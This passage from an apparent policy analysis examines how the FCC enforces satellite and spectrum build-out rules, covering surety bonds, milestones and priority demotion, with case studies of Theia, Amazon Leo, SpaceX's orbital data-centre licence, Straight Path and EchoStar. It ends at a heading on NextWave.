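Theia, an American start-up, got a licence in May 2019 for 112 satellites and eight spares. By November 2021 a court had put the company in receivership, with an outsider in charge of its assets. *FCC Won't Waive Surety Bond For NGSO Satellites* (Foretek, 2025) describes Theia as the company at the centre of an alleged $250 million fraud. The licence was among the assets the receiver had to sell, and the court approved a buyer in October 2023.

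Theia had not posted the full $5 million at the start. The FCC let licensees begin with a smaller bond and increase it as the amount required by the formula rose, and Theia had last raised its bond to $4.34 million. In January 2024 the surety sent a non-renewal notice to an address Theia had not used for years. In April the receiver asked the surety to extend and enlarge the bond, and the surety refused. On May 16, 2024, the required amount reached $4.35 million, $10,000 more than Theia's bond, and the licence became void that day under its own terms.

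Theia's receiver asked the FCC to overlook the gap in the surety bond so that the sale could go through, arguing that the buyer had money and would use the frequencies. The FCC refused in *Request for Retroactive Waiver of Surety Bond Requirement* (2025) and said that the whole $4.34 million was payable to the Treasury. Theia had chosen to save money by topping up the bond in stages, so it bore the risk. It had shown no sign of building anything since the grant, and neither it nor the buyer had explained how they could have had half the satellites in orbit by the first milestone, in May 2025. The buyer was free to apply for its own licence.

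The bond ended Theia's licence about a year before the milestone would have, but not in the way the FCC had planned in 2015. The growing liability was supposed to make Theia give up early. Instead, the receiver kept the licence for two and a half years while the liability rose from about $2.67 million to $4.34 million. That makes sense for an insolvent company, since the loss falls on its surety. The surety had a reason to stop, and its refusal to continue ended the licence. If the receiver had found another surety, or had bought the full bond at the start, the licence would have lasted until the milestone.

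Evidence that milestones have ended licences is patchier. The FCC says that it has enforced them strictly, and cites decisions from 2000, 2007 and 2011. It has also given extensions, including a year for the operator Space Norway because of the pandemic. Dunstan thinks that operators have gamed the system with extension requests. Teledesic's surrender proves little either way, since a company can hand back a licence simply because it has run out of money. These cases do not show how often idle licences end, which one would want to know before copying the rule.

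### Amazon's missed milestone

Amazon received its licence on July 30, 2020, for a broadband network called Project Kuiper, since renamed Amazon Leo. It had to have half of the 3,232 licensed satellites, or 1,616, working by July 30, 2026. In January 2026 it told the FCC that it had launched 180 and expected to have about 700 by the deadline. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Amazon Leo Deadline Waiver* put the total in early June at 331, about a fifth of the number required.

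Amazon blamed its launch companies, whose rockets were late and were then delayed further by bad weather, technical faults and government missions that went first. Engadget's *FCC relaxes Amazon's satellite internet deadline* reports that by June two of the rockets Amazon was counting on, Vulcan and New Glenn, were grounded, New Glenn after an explosion on its launch pad on May 29. Broadband Breakfast also mentions an unexpected redesign. That sounds more like Amazon's own doing, although Amazon told the FCC that late launches had held up the prototypes it needed to finish the design. By June, its factory could make 30 satellites a week.

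Amazon asked for two more years to reach the halfway milestone or, if refused, a waiver. On June 5, the FCC's *Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026) gave it a limited waiver. Amazon could keep launching satellites after July 30, 2026, whereas the ordinary rule would have limited its network to those already in orbit. The deadline for all 3,232 satellites remained July 30, 2029. Amazon had not asked to keep its bond and the FCC did not offer, so Amazon would forfeit the bond, which had reached the formula's $5 million maximum, if it missed the 2026 deadline.

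Instead of the cap, the FCC temporarily took away priority. Any satellite that Amazon launches after July 30, 2026 ranks behind the networks in Amazon's own processing rounds and equal to newer systems, such as one that the FCC licensed to SpaceX in January 2026. GeekWire explains that Amazon must make sure these satellites do not interfere with other constellations. They regain their priority on March 30, 2028, or earlier if Amazon reaches the halfway mark of 1,616 satellites. That date moves up to October 30, 2027 if Amazon can certify that it has built enough satellites to reach the halfway mark and bought the launches to carry them.

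SpaceX, whose Starlink network has more than 10 million subscribers, opposed the request. It wanted all the late satellites moved permanently to a new processing round, though it did not object to Amazon launching more. It argued that other operators plan their networks on the assumption that the FCC will enforce its milestones, and that if a licence that should have shrunk to a few hundred satellites stays at 3,232, everyone has more interference to manage. The FCC replied that Amazon's conduct had shown it meant to build, so other operators should have been planning for the full constellation from the start.

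That reply is not very satisfying. Operators plan around a milestone because they can't tell how a neighbour's project will turn out, and the milestone is of little use to them if the FCC excuses anyone who has spent enough. Amazon had put more than $10 billion into the project, and few other licensees could show a similar investment.

But the FCC had a good reason not to apply the cap. SpaceX was the only company selling broadband from low orbit to American consumers, and the cap would have stopped its nearest rival, Amazon, at a tenth of its planned size. A use-it-or-lose-it rule can protect an incumbent in this way, because the incumbent has usually finished building and the newcomer has not. The FCC also found that launch delays do not raise the concern about warehousing that milestones are meant to address. Amazon was in much the same position as a data-centre developer whose transformers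 arrive late. Theia could not make this argument because it had built nothing. The two decisions are consistent if the test is whether the licensee can show evidence of construction.

The temporary penalty is flawed because the late satellites regain their rank in March 2028 even if Amazon is still short of halfway. After that, only the 2029 deadline puts pressure on Amazon, which will probably miss it. On November 15, 2026, a Vulcan rocket failed about ten minutes into its flight and destroyed 40 Amazon satellites. Popa (2026), in *‘Today, we did not meet that standard’*, reports that this was the first mission lost by the rocket's maker, United Launch Alliance, since the company was founded in 2006. Amazon had booked 38 Vulcan launches to carry nearly half the constellation. Canales (2026), in *Without Vulcan, Amazon Leo’s Booked Launches Can’t Finish the Constellation by 2029*, calculates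 that Amazon's other contracted rockets could not carry the rest of the constellation in time even if every one flew on schedule. Unless Vulcan recovers quickly or Amazon buys more launches, the FCC will have to choose between a cap and another waiver, this time with a much larger network in orbit and many more customers.

### A later place in line

The July 2026 order made loss of priority the standard penalty for systems in a processing round. The deadlines are still six and nine years. An operator that misses the halfway milestone now keeps its right to launch every satellite, but the whole system moves to the round that is open on the day of the missed deadline. In the FCC's example, a system in the 2027 round is licensed on July 1, 2027. If it misses its milestone on June 30, 2033, it joins the 2033 round and has the same priority as companies that have just applied.

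This is harsher than what Amazon got. The demotion covers satellites that are already working as well as late ones, and an operator can't reverse it by catching up. Amazon asked the FCC to demote only the satellites that an operator had not yet built, but the FCC declined. An operator can still run a demoted system while it works out arrangements with the operators that now have priority, as long as it doesn't interfere with their systems. It has to protect those systems only until ten years after the first licence in its original round, which will usually leave about four years.

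Systems outside the rounds have no priority to lose. The FCC adopted the ITU's timetable for them but kept its own cap, although Amazon had also asked for the ITU's staged cuts.

| Rule | Halfway deadline | What happens if the operator misses it |
|---|---|---|
| FCC until July 2026 | 6 years | Keeps only the satellites in orbit; forfeits the bond |
| Amazon's waiver | 6 years | Later satellites lose priority for up to 20 months; forfeits the bond |
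| FCC now, in a processing round | 6 years | Whole system moves to a later round; can still launch the rest |
| FCC now, outside a round | 12 years | Keeps only the satellites in orbit; no bond to forfeit |
| ITU | 12 years | Keeps twice the number in orbit |

The FCC argues for the change on the grounds that a cap can stop a network that people would have used. An operator capped at 45% of its planned satellites might have too few to run a service, and one that expects this has little reason to keep launching. The Amazon case also suggests that demotion is a more credible threat than a cap, because every large licensee now knows that the FCC was not prepared to cap a $10 billion network.

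Demotion also falls more heavily on hoarders than on builders. A speculator is mainly selling the licence's priority, and a company that wants to obstruct its rivals needs that priority, so either one loses most of the licence's value. A genuine builder loses some capacity where the sky is crowded and almost nothing if nobody else wants the band. But a hoarder keeps full priority for six years. At that point a system with no satellites loses its licence, but an operator with one working satellite can keep its licence for the rest of the constellation, at lower priority, until year nine. In that respect the new rule is easier to satisfy with token use than the old one.

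### The bond that shrinks

Since July 2026, only operators that choose to join a processing round have to post a bond. Within 30 days of the grant they must put up $10 million, whatever the size of the system, and the amount then falls according to

bond = $10,000,000 − $10,000,000 × D / (0.9 × A)

where D is now the number of satellites deployed and A the number authorised. It reaches zero when 90% of the constellation is up. An operator that surrenders its licence before then forfeits what is left. One that stops at 90% loses the right to launch the remainder at the nine-year deadline but pays nothing.

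The FCC said it was acting partly on experience. It found that a bond that rises early in the licence term "does not encourage surrendering licenses of speculative systems particularly well", and that the bond's low starting point makes speculative applications cheap. Theia's licence fits the first finding. The FCC also expects operators to build faster to get their money back, and neighbouring operators to learn sooner which systems are real.

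An applicant that files on a whim and gives up after a year now loses $10 million, up from $1.67 million. With a 5% chance of building, its expected loss rises from about $1.6 million to $9.5 million, which should deter anyone hoping to make a few million dollars on resale. But like any bond that shrinks with deployment, the new one gives a failed project little reason to leave early, apart from avoiding the surety's fees and the FCC's yearly charges. The FCC seems to have decided that keeping speculators out is easier than persuading them to leave, and the Theia case suggests that this is a reasonable bet.

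SES, which operates geostationary satellites, objected to removing the bond for them. These satellites still have a five-year milestone, but an operator that misses it now forfeits no money. SES argued that an operator could therefore block an orbital position at little cost until the deadline. It wanted to keep the rising bond, perhaps with a discount for fees already paid. TechFreedom also wanted a geostationary bond, because the positions are so scarce. Other geostationary operators replied that the satellites are expensive enough to deter speculative applicants and that bonds tie up money that new companies need. The FCC agreed with these operators and removed the bond.

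Yearly fees partly replace the missing bonds. In June 2025 the FCC decided to charge them on every authorised space station, not just those already operating, so that operators pay to hold a licence even before they use it. When the operator Viasat warned that the ITU's slow timetable would tempt companies outside the rounds to apply for inflated constellations, the FCC cited these fees and such systems' lack of any priority that would let them obstruct others.

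Commenters disagreed more about how fast the bond should fall. TechFreedom proposed releasing half of it once 10% of the satellites were in orbit and the rest at 50%. It argued that most of the risk in a constellation comes at the beginning, and that an operator that has finished its design and launched a first batch will very likely complete the system unless its financing fails. That is also when the operator most needs cash, because it is paying for launches and has too few satellites to sell a service. SES wanted the bond to reach zero at 50%, arguing that holding it until 90% punishes an operator that builds a useful network a little smaller than planned. The FCC accepted that several formulas would be reasonable and said it preferred a simple one.

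Amazon supported a shrinking bond but objected to its size. The FCC had proposed an amount that grew with the size of the constellation, and Amazon estimated that a system of 15,000 satellites would need $135 million up front, or $9,000 a satellite. At that rate, its present licence would have required about $29 million. Amazon also warned that a plan to exempt small systems would lead companies to split large ones up. The FCC dropped both the growing amount and the exemption. It said a flat amount reflects the equal rights that everyone in a round receives and does not push operators towards smaller constellations than they need.

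However, the flat amount favours large companies. For a start-up with 100 satellites, $10 million is $100,000 per satellite, compared with about $3,100 for a constellation the size of Amazon's.

Amazon's present licence fell under the older formula, but the new one would have put little pressure on a company like it. With 331 of 3,232 satellites in orbit, the bond would have fallen by $10 million × 331 / 2,908.8, or about $1.14 million. The remaining $8.9 million or so is less than 0.1% of the $10 billion or more that Amazon has invested. Each further launch of 40 satellites would release about $138,000, which is too little to make any company launch sooner, and Amazon could not have done so anyway. TechFreedom's version would have left $5 million pledged at the same point, and SES's, which kept the scaling by size, would have left $12.85 million. Neither amount would have changed anything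 for Amazon, because it had far more to lose from a lower place in the priority order or a cap on its network.

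## What happened when satellite rules met an orbital AI data centre?

On January 30, 2026, SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to one million satellites that would work as data centres. Ten months later, the FCC approved the request. It required no bond and gave SpaceX seven years to get one satellite working.

SpaceX has applied to the FCC to put data centres in orbit, a project it now calls Starmind. They would need no grid connection because each satellite would run its AI chips on solar power. It would radiate its heat into space and send its results by laser to SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which would relay them to the ground. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km for the satellites and quotes SpaceX's hope for a civilisation that can "harness the Sun's full power".

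### A right that shuts nobody out

The satellites would use radio only as a backup for the lasers. SpaceX asked to do this on a "non-interference, unprotected basis", so its satellites must not interfere with operators that have a protected right to the band, and SpaceX can't complain if those operators interfere with its satellites.

The FCC's older rules still applied in January, so SpaceX faced a bond of up to $5 million and a six-year deadline to deploy half the constellation, which would have required launching about 228 satellites a day. It asked the FCC to waive the bond, the milestones and the processing round. In *Waiver Requests*, an attachment to the application, SpaceX argued that "there is no risk of warehousing" because it would neither cause interference nor claim protection from interference. It also cited the FCC's October 2025 proposal, in which the agency saw little benefit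 in requiring a bond for a system that has no priority and is unlikely to deprive other systems of resources.

This is a good argument for spectrum. A speculator could hardly resell an unprotected right, because the buyer could ask the FCC for the same right, and a company that wanted to block a rival would gain nothing from holding one. In the filing calculation, F is close to zero. A data centre that agreed to draw power only when nobody else needed it would be similar, since it could leave its connection idle for years without making anyone wait.

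The argument does assume that the FCC could enforce the condition. According to SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), Viasat had estimated the interference as if every satellite transmitted all the time. SpaceX replied that a satellite would use radio only while engineers were fixing its laser link. That is reassuring for a small fleet. But with several hundred thousand satellites in orbit, the FCC would be reluctant to order SpaceX to turn off the backup radios, because radio might be the only way to steer a satellite whose laser had failed.

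The FCC's proposal also referred to "resources", which covers more than spectrum. SpaceX's opponents concentrated on the rest.

### Orbits and launches

Amazon was the only company to oppose the bond waiver. According to SpaceX, Amazon objected to "speculative warehousing" and to the effect that such a large constellation would have on orbital resources, however it used its radios. Amazon also warned of a "wall of satellites" that would obstruct other companies' launches. Blue Origin, the rocket company that SpaceX calls Amazon's sister company, accepted that operators can share low orbits but wanted the FCC to state in the licence that SpaceX gained no right to particular altitudes. Viasat raised concerns about congestion and collisions. NASA offered suggestions and said it would need to know the orbits and the deployment schedule to work out when rockets could still launch.

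SpaceX answered that it had never claimed any orbit for itself. It said it had launched more than 10,000 Starlink satellites without seriously restricting anyone's launch times, and that it would share its satellites' positions and coordinate with other launch companies. It also accused Amazon of contradicting itself by calling the project both unlikely to happen and a threat to competition.

SpaceX's main evidence was a calculation that the full constellation would occupy 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km in altitude. To get this figure, it added up the volumes of imaginary tubes, each 1 km wide, around the 1,544 orbital paths in its sample layout. The Center for Space Environmentalism (2026) called this a "volume" fallacy, and the method does have a serious flaw. It counts a path with one satellite the same as a path with 11,000, so a constellation with one satellite on each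 path, 1,544 in total, would also have come out at 0.005%.

The average also doesn't show where the satellites would go. In the sample layout, nearly 500,000 of them share 44 paths in sun-synchronous orbits, which can keep a satellite in almost constant sunlight. Satellites on the lower of these paths would be about 4 km apart. Szondy (2026) reports in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* that each would be 70 to 75 metres across. Other companies planning orbital data centres also want constant sunlight, so the empty space elsewhere is a poor substitute for them. In SpaceX's defence, satellites following one another along the same path rarely risk colliding, and packing them into a few paths leaves more gaps for other operators.

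### What the FCC ordered

On November 25, 2026, the FCC's Space Bureau licensed up to a million satellites at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 km in order DA 26-1273, denying the petitions from Amazon's subsidiary Kuiper Systems, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) notes that the radio permission covers only backup and emergency use, on the unprotected terms SpaceX had offered.

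The FCC did not fully clear SpaceX's plan for a million satellites. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) reports that the FCC accepted the company's plan for avoiding debris only below 600 km, while SpaceX's layout puts nearly all the satellites higher. Most of them therefore still depend on a debris plan that the FCC has not accepted. The FCC also deferred a request to leave dead satellites in high orbits or in orbit around the Sun. Canales used to work for Viasat, but these points describe what the order contains.

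SpaceX got what it wanted on the bond but not on the milestones. Canales explains that the rules the FCC adopted in July 2026 require no bond from systems outside a processing round, so SpaceX owes none. The rules had in effect turned SpaceX's request on the bond into general policy while its application was pending. They kept milestones for such systems, on the ITU's slower timetable, and the FCC gave SpaceX those dates, which Smith (2026) lists in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*.

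| Deadline (November 25) | Satellites required | Average per day since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | – |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 137 |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 365 |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 |

The daily averages are for a company that does the minimum at each stage. SpaceX can start earlier and spread the work out.

The FCC thus accepted half of SpaceX's reasoning. If an unprotected right really could not be warehoused, milestones would be as unnecessary as a bond. Milestones are meant, as Smith notes, to stop operators from holding unused frequencies that others want. That reason barely applies to a company with no priority over anyone.

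A bond would have made little difference anyway. If SpaceX had joined a processing round, it would have posted the flat $10 million bond, or $10 per authorised satellite. The bond reaches zero at 90% deployment, so each satellite launched would have released about $11.

Under the version that the FCC dropped, the bond would have grown with the constellation. At the $9,000 per satellite that Amazon had complained about, SpaceX would have needed a bond of $9 billion for a million satellites and $450 million for 50,000, which would have given it a strong reason to ask for the number it expected to launch. Under the actual rules, the bond was no larger for a million satellites than for a thousand.

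The FCC also did not judge whether the project was realistic. According to Canales, it said that the commercial viability of orbital data centres was not for it to decide. The deadlines are therefore the only test of whether SpaceX is serious.

### One satellite in seven years

The 2033 deadline can catch a company that never raises the money for a single satellite, but it puts little pressure on SpaceX, which already builds satellites and rockets. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Orders 6,000 Racks for Orbital Data Center in 2027* (2026) describes an order of 6,000 racks of computers for 2027 and a planned one-gigawatt deployment in space. If even a small part of that launches on time, SpaceX will meet its first milestone about six years early. If the plan falls through, SpaceX could still meet the milestone by launching one satellite with a few old chips.

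Seven years is much too long for a rule meant to show whether a company is using its AI computing rights. AI chip makers release a new generation every year or two, so the hardware in 2033 will be several generations newer than today's. The plans in the application would be obsolete by the time the FCC learned that nothing had happened.

But a short deadline could be worse. Chips improve so fast that waiting is valuable even for a company that intends to build. The Haynesville gas drillers sank unprofitable wells to keep their leases, and a two-year deadline might similarly push an operator to launch chips it already expected to replace. Replacing them would probably require launching another satellite, whereas an owner on the ground can just swap out the old rack.

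It also makes the number of satellites a poor measure of use. Suppose the computing power of each new satellite doubles every two years. A satellite launched in 2035 would then have the computing power of about 22 launched in 2026, and 100,000 of the new ones would exceed the computing power of the million that SpaceX first proposed. Yet if SpaceX stopped there, it would miss the 2038 milestone, while a satellite full of ageing chips that nobody rents still counts towards it. The reports that the FCC requires twice a year would not show how much computing the satellites did either. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) says that they must cover how many satellites SpaceX has deployed, how many communicated with Earth and how many it has removed from operation.

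SpaceX will probably miss the later stages. Canales counts about 145 launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared for Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. Fourteen years at that rate gives about 2,030 launches, so each would have to carry nearly 500 satellites to reach a million by 2040, even if none needed replacing. SpaceX says in a securities filing that its goal of 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year "will require thousands of launches per year".

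Missing a milestone would do SpaceX little harm, however, because of the same terms that keep this licence from blocking rivals' use of spectrum. If SpaceX had 60,000 satellites in orbit and the FCC capped the licence at that number, it would lose permission only for satellites it had not launched, and it could then apply for more. An operator in a processing round goes to the back of the line if it has to reapply, but SpaceX has no place in line to lose.

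### What an idle licence keeps from others

The licence does not use up a fixed supply of orbital computing. The FCC has set no total for such systems and is still reviewing other applications. Smith cites a Secure World Foundation list of nine companies planning orbital data centres, five of them American. If SpaceX launches nothing, its licence doesn't reduce the number of satellites the others may request or deprive them of chips. If SpaceX bought racks and left them in a warehouse, that would take computing capacity out of use, but it could do so without any licence.

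Orbital room is scarcer, and here Amazon had a point. Being free to share an orbit does little for a newcomer if hundreds of thousands of satellites are already there. But this harm comes from using the licence, since a satellite that SpaceX never launches is in nobody's way. SpaceX was therefore partly right about the contradiction in Amazon's case. A company has to launch satellites to crowd others out of an orbit, whereas it can keep them out of protected spectrum without building anything.

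An unused licence can still make planning harder. A company choosing an altitude for its own satellites has to guess whether SpaceX will put 250,000 nearby, and so does NASA when it plans launches. Milestones would help if they showed early on whether SpaceX will deploy them, but a milestone of one satellite by 2033 shows almost nothing. Frequent updates on the planned orbits and launch dates would be more useful.

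A stricter use-it-or-lose-it rule would worsen the crowding, because it would give SpaceX a reason to fill the best orbits sooner, whether or not customers wanted the computing. To limit the crowding, a regulator would have to cap the number of satellites in each orbit or charge for each one.

Access to rockets is a separate problem. Amazon has booked launches on SpaceX's Falcon 9, but if SpaceX needed thousands of launches a year for its own data centres, it would have less reason to sell any to a competitor. The FCC's milestones could add to that pressure, because only SpaceX's own satellites count towards its target.

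## How have holders of mobile spectrum met or evaded construction deadlines?

Straight Path, EchoStar and NextWave each held US mobile licences worth billions of dollars but used them to serve few or no customers. The FCC took back or threatened to take back licences from all three, but each still sold licences for billions.

### What a licensee has to build

A company that holds spectrum for a network of masts usually faces a coverage test. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on EchoStar's sale to SpaceX sets out the tests for three of EchoStar's bands. By a final deadline, the licensee had to offer a signal to 70% of the people in each licence area in one band, and to 75% in the other two. If it fell short in an area, its licence there would end automatically, and it could not regain that licence if the FCC later offered it again. Because the test applied area by area, a company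 that met it in Illinois but not in Montana would lose only its Montana licences.

A population test encourages the licensee to build in cities, where one mast reaches many people. An area test also requires building in sparsely populated areas, at a much higher cost per customer. Both tests only require the licensee to offer service, so a network with hardly any subscribers can pass.

In some bands the FCC has used a vaguer test called "substantial service", which its rules defined as "sound, favorable, and substantially above a level of mediocre service". The test suits bands where a licensee might connect office buildings to each other, since a population figure would mean little there. But the licensee itself argues that it has met the test, in a written filing ten years after getting the licence.

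A licensee that meets its construction deadline must then keep operating. Under the current discontinuance rule, a mobile company's licence ends if it goes 180 consecutive days without serving even one customer unaffiliated with it. The FCC learns much of what a mobile licensee has built from the licensee's own filings, whereas satellites in orbit are easy to count.

### Straight Path's temporary equipment

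Straight Path had licences covering the whole country at 39 GHz and others at 28 GHz. Pressman (2017), in *Bidding War Could Erupt for This Tiny Airwave Holder After FCC Deal*, traces them to auctions in the 1990s. The telecoms company IDT acquired them in 2001 from Winstar, a bankrupt wireless firm, and spun off Straight Path in 2013. In the year to July 2016, Straight Path's revenue was less than $2.2 million.

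In 2013 and 2014 Straight Path told the FCC that it had provided substantial service, and the FCC accepted this and renewed the licences. In November 2015 an anonymous report, published under the name Sinclair Upton Research, alleged that most of the systems in those filings had never existed at the sites listed. Straight Path hired a law firm to investigate. The lawyers found documents and witnesses to show that the company had installed equipment, but concluded that the equipment had probably stayed at each site only briefly. They found no sign that any of it was still there.

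Straight Path's defence was that its filings had met the test, that the FCC had accepted them, and that the discontinuance rule did not apply to its 39 GHz licences. The defence was arguable, because testing what a licensee has built by a certain date encourages it to build something just for that date. No court ruled on the argument, because the company settled in January 2017. Kelley Drye's *The FCC Fines Straight Path $ 100 Million* notes that Straight Path admitted what its lawyers had found but did not have to admit breaking any rule. Enforcement in this case depended on an outsider, who checked the sites after the FCC had accepted the filings.

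In its consent decree with the FCC, Straight Path agreed to pay $15 million in four instalments and to surrender 196 of its 39 GHz licences. It had twelve months to apply to sell the rest. If it missed that deadline, it had to pay another $85 million or hand the remaining licences back. The Treasury would get 20% of the proceeds of any sale. The buyer could not be an earlier owner of the licences or anyone who had held more than 5% of Straight Path, which stopped insiders from moving the licences to a sister company. The FCC also agreed not to pursue the company under the discontinuance rule while Straight Path looked for a buyer. Otherwise the idle licences might have ended before anyone could buy them.

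The head of the FCC's enforcement bureau called squatting on spectrum "fundamentally inconsistent with the public good". Pressman reports that the company's shares rose 34% on the day of the settlement, though it was still worth less than $500 million. In April 2017 AT&T agreed to buy it for $1.6 billion. Verizon then outbid AT&T and completed the purchase in February 2018 for about $3.1 billion. The Treasury's 20% came to roughly $600 million, and the shareholders received about $2.4 billion in Verizon stock.

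Straight Path's shareholders kept about four-fifths of the gain. Most of the gain came from the FCC's own decision in July 2016 to open these bands to mobile use, just as carriers began testing 5G. Straight Path's licenses had worked like an option, and its brief installations let it keep them until their value rose.

The settlement also allows a rough comparison of a sale with a forfeiture, because some of the 39 GHz licences were sold and others were surrendered. The FCC held the surrendered spectrum for about three years before auctioning the band again between December 2019 and March 2020. Verizon had its licences two years before that auction ended, but it built its first 5G service mainly at 28 GHz. The sale therefore probably brought the 39 GHz band to users only a little sooner, if at all.

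### EchoStar's 5G network

EchoStar's case is harder to judge because its subsidiary Dish built a real network. Dish, a satellite-television company that EchoStar took over at the end of 2023, had spent years collecting mobile licences. In 2019 T-Mobile wanted to buy Sprint, which would leave the United States with three national mobile networks. Dish agreed to buy Sprint's Boost Mobile brand and build a fourth network. The FCC gave Dish more time to build on several bands. In return, Dish had to provide 5G broadband specifically, and it promised not to sell one set of licences for six years without the FCC's approval.

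EchoStar's subsidiary Dish Wireless and its affiliates spent more than $13 billion on the network from 2020 to 2025, according to a bankruptcy filing quoted in the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) of July 30. In September 2024 EchoStar asked for more time on some licences and offered to build faster on others by the end of that year. The final deadlines for the spectrum now going to SpaceX fell in June and October 2025. EchoStar told the FCC that it had finished building for some of those licences and asked for another extension on the rest.

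In May 2025 Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, opened an inquiry into whether EchoStar was meeting its 5G obligations. EchoStar said it had met them, with a network that reached more than 80% of the population by the end of 2024. But it still carried most of its customers' traffic on AT&T's and T-Mobile's networks. A company can do this and still pass a coverage test, which counts the people it could serve. EchoStar withheld about $500 million in interest payments for a few weeks, and the press reported that it was preparing for bankruptcy. It agreed to sell 50 MHz of spectrum to AT&T in August and other licences to SpaceX in September. It described the AT&T deal as a step towards resolving the FCC's inquiries.

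The FCC approved both sales on May 12, 2026, without deciding whether EchoStar had passed the coverage tests for the licences going to SpaceX. It treated those licences as active because EchoStar had filed either a notice of construction or a request for more time for each one. Once SpaceX had new deadlines, the FCC declared all the filings moot. The licence for any area that fell short in June 2025 was supposed to end automatically, but a pending request kept it active for eleven months, until the FCC approved the sale.

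### Who paid for the network

EchoStar expects about $43 billion from selling spectrum licences to AT&T and SpaceX. AT&T paid $23 billion, and SpaceX is to provide about $8 billion in cash, more than $10 billion in its own stock and $2 billion towards interest payments. The reported cost of $13.5 billion for EchoStar's licences matches the cost of only those that went to AT&T, which EchoStar bought at auction for about $6.2 billion in 2017 and $7.3 billion in 2022. After deducting a 5% annual return on that money, EchoStar's gain on the sale to AT&T would be around $4 billion. The licences going to SpaceX cost EchoStar at least $4 billion, mostly more than ten years ago, and should bring in about $20 billion. EchoStar therefore profits most from the licences it held longest, which are in bands that the FCC called underutilised.

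The network itself lost money. EchoStar began abandoning parts of it in 2025 and recorded a $16.48 billion charge. Including the network, EchoStar spent at least $30 billion to get its $43 billion, a modest return for so many years. A speculator that kept the licences and built nothing would have done better, provided the FCC let it sell. Like the Haynesville gas drillers, EchoStar built to meet a deadline. It then took much of its network out of service, a large cost to weigh against whatever the deadlines achieved.

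Part of the cost fell on the companies that built the network. Starting in September 2025, Dish Wireless told thousands of tower owners, fibre companies and other contractors that it no longer had to perform its contracts. Dish Wireless did not own the licences and was not entitled to any money from the sales, so the contractors faced the same judgment-proof problem as a regulator. The contractors asked the FCC to make EchoStar honour the contracts as a condition of the sales. EchoStar replied that it had settled with hundreds of vendors and that forcing it to put money in escrow would be illegal.

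The FCC required a $2.4 billion trust fund, from which anyone with a settlement or court judgment for work on the network can claim. The trustee first pays claims of up to $100,000, then larger sums already owed. After five years, it pays as much as it can of the future rent that tower owners had expected. Any money left goes back to EchoStar. Dish Wireless filed for bankruptcy on June 30, 2026. Its filing raised the possibility of using the fund to repay an $8.8 billion loan from another EchoStar company, which would have emptied it. The FCC ruled this out on July 30, two days after EchoStar had paid the money in.

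The fund is too small to pay everything the contractors are seeking. Three tower companies alone were seeking more than $7 billion, according to *Dish Wireless Bankruptcy Case on Two-Week Pause for Negotiations* (Neenan, 2026). On December 4, Dish Wireless told the bankruptcy judge that it had settled 40 larger claims for about $804 million. Those creditors had asked for $2.74 billion, according to *Dish Reaches Settlements with Former Business Partners for $824 Million* (Neenan, 2026), so they settled for about 29 cents on the dollar. Crown Castle, the tower company with the largest claim, had not settled.

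This could make construction conditions harder to enforce. Contractors who saw what happened to EchoStar's tower owners may ask the next new entrant for cash in advance or a guarantee from its parent company. Such terms, like a large bond, would be harder for a start-up to meet than for a dominant carrier.

### What the buyers must build

The FCC gave AT&T special authority to use EchoStar's 3.45 GHz spectrum soon after the companies announced the sale. Within weeks AT&T had put it into service at 23,000 sites, and download speeds on its 5G network rose by up to 80%, according to an FCC announcement (2026). The sale closed on July 28, 2026. AT&T gets no extra time to build in the 3.45 GHz band. In the 600 MHz band, it must build years faster than it had asked to, and faster than the FCC normally requires after an auction.

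SpaceX has much longer to meet its deadline. It wants to connect ordinary phones directly to satellites, and the FCC agreed that satellites and masts can't serve the same place on the same frequencies because they would interfere. The FCC therefore waived the old coverage tests. Land coverage alone would be a weak test for a satellite network, which passes over the whole country anyway, so the new conditions measure the quality of the connection outdoors. SpaceX must meet them across 90% of the land in each licence area.

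| Deadline | Signal strength relative to interference and noise | Share of the time | Minimum upload speed per MHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2029 | 5 dB (about 3 to 1) | 70% | 100 kbps |
| November 30, 2031 | 5 dB | 80% | 200 kbps |
| November 30, 2036 | 10 dB (10 to 1) | 90% | 300 kbps |

The upload figure is for a user whose uploads are slower than those of 95% of users. It works out to 1 megabit per second on a 10 MHz channel in 2029 and 3 in 2036. SpaceX must also meet 2029 and 2036 targets for how much data each satellite beam carries.

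If SpaceX misses the 2029 targets for a licence, its final deadline comes a year earlier. Missing the 2031 targets makes it another two years earlier. If SpaceX misses the final targets, it loses the licence for that area and cannot get it back. The earlier deadline gives a slow builder less time to finish, but it lets the FCC reclaim a failing licence in 2033 instead of 2036.

The conditions are better than the old ones in one respect, because SpaceX must support each claim with real measurements, such as ground tests or network logs, under a plan the FCC approves beforehand. Equipment that was installed for a week and then removed, as Straight Path's probably was, would be much harder to pass off as a service.

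The public has, however, given up a lot on timing. EchoStar's construction deadlines for this spectrum were in 2025, and SpaceX's final one is in 2036. The companies expect the final transfer around November 30, 2027, but EchoStar warns investors that neither the timing nor the closing is certain. The Rural Wireless Association, which represents small carriers, and Liberty Latin America, which runs a network in Puerto Rico, opposed the waiver. The association argued that such a large change required new rules and a public consultation. The FCC thought it would be wasteful to make SpaceX build masts it did not want. It was probably right, but this does not explain why the final deadline had to be as late as 2036.

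The fourth national network is also gone. A federal judge has released Dish from its commitment to build and run one, according to Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment*. Boost Mobile still operates, using its own core network and AT&T's masts. SpaceX may become a serious competitor, as the FCC hopes. But the Open Technology Institute and Public Knowledge, two consumer groups that supported the sale, did not expect the sale to improve competition in the foreseeable future.

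### NextWave and the limits of forfeiture

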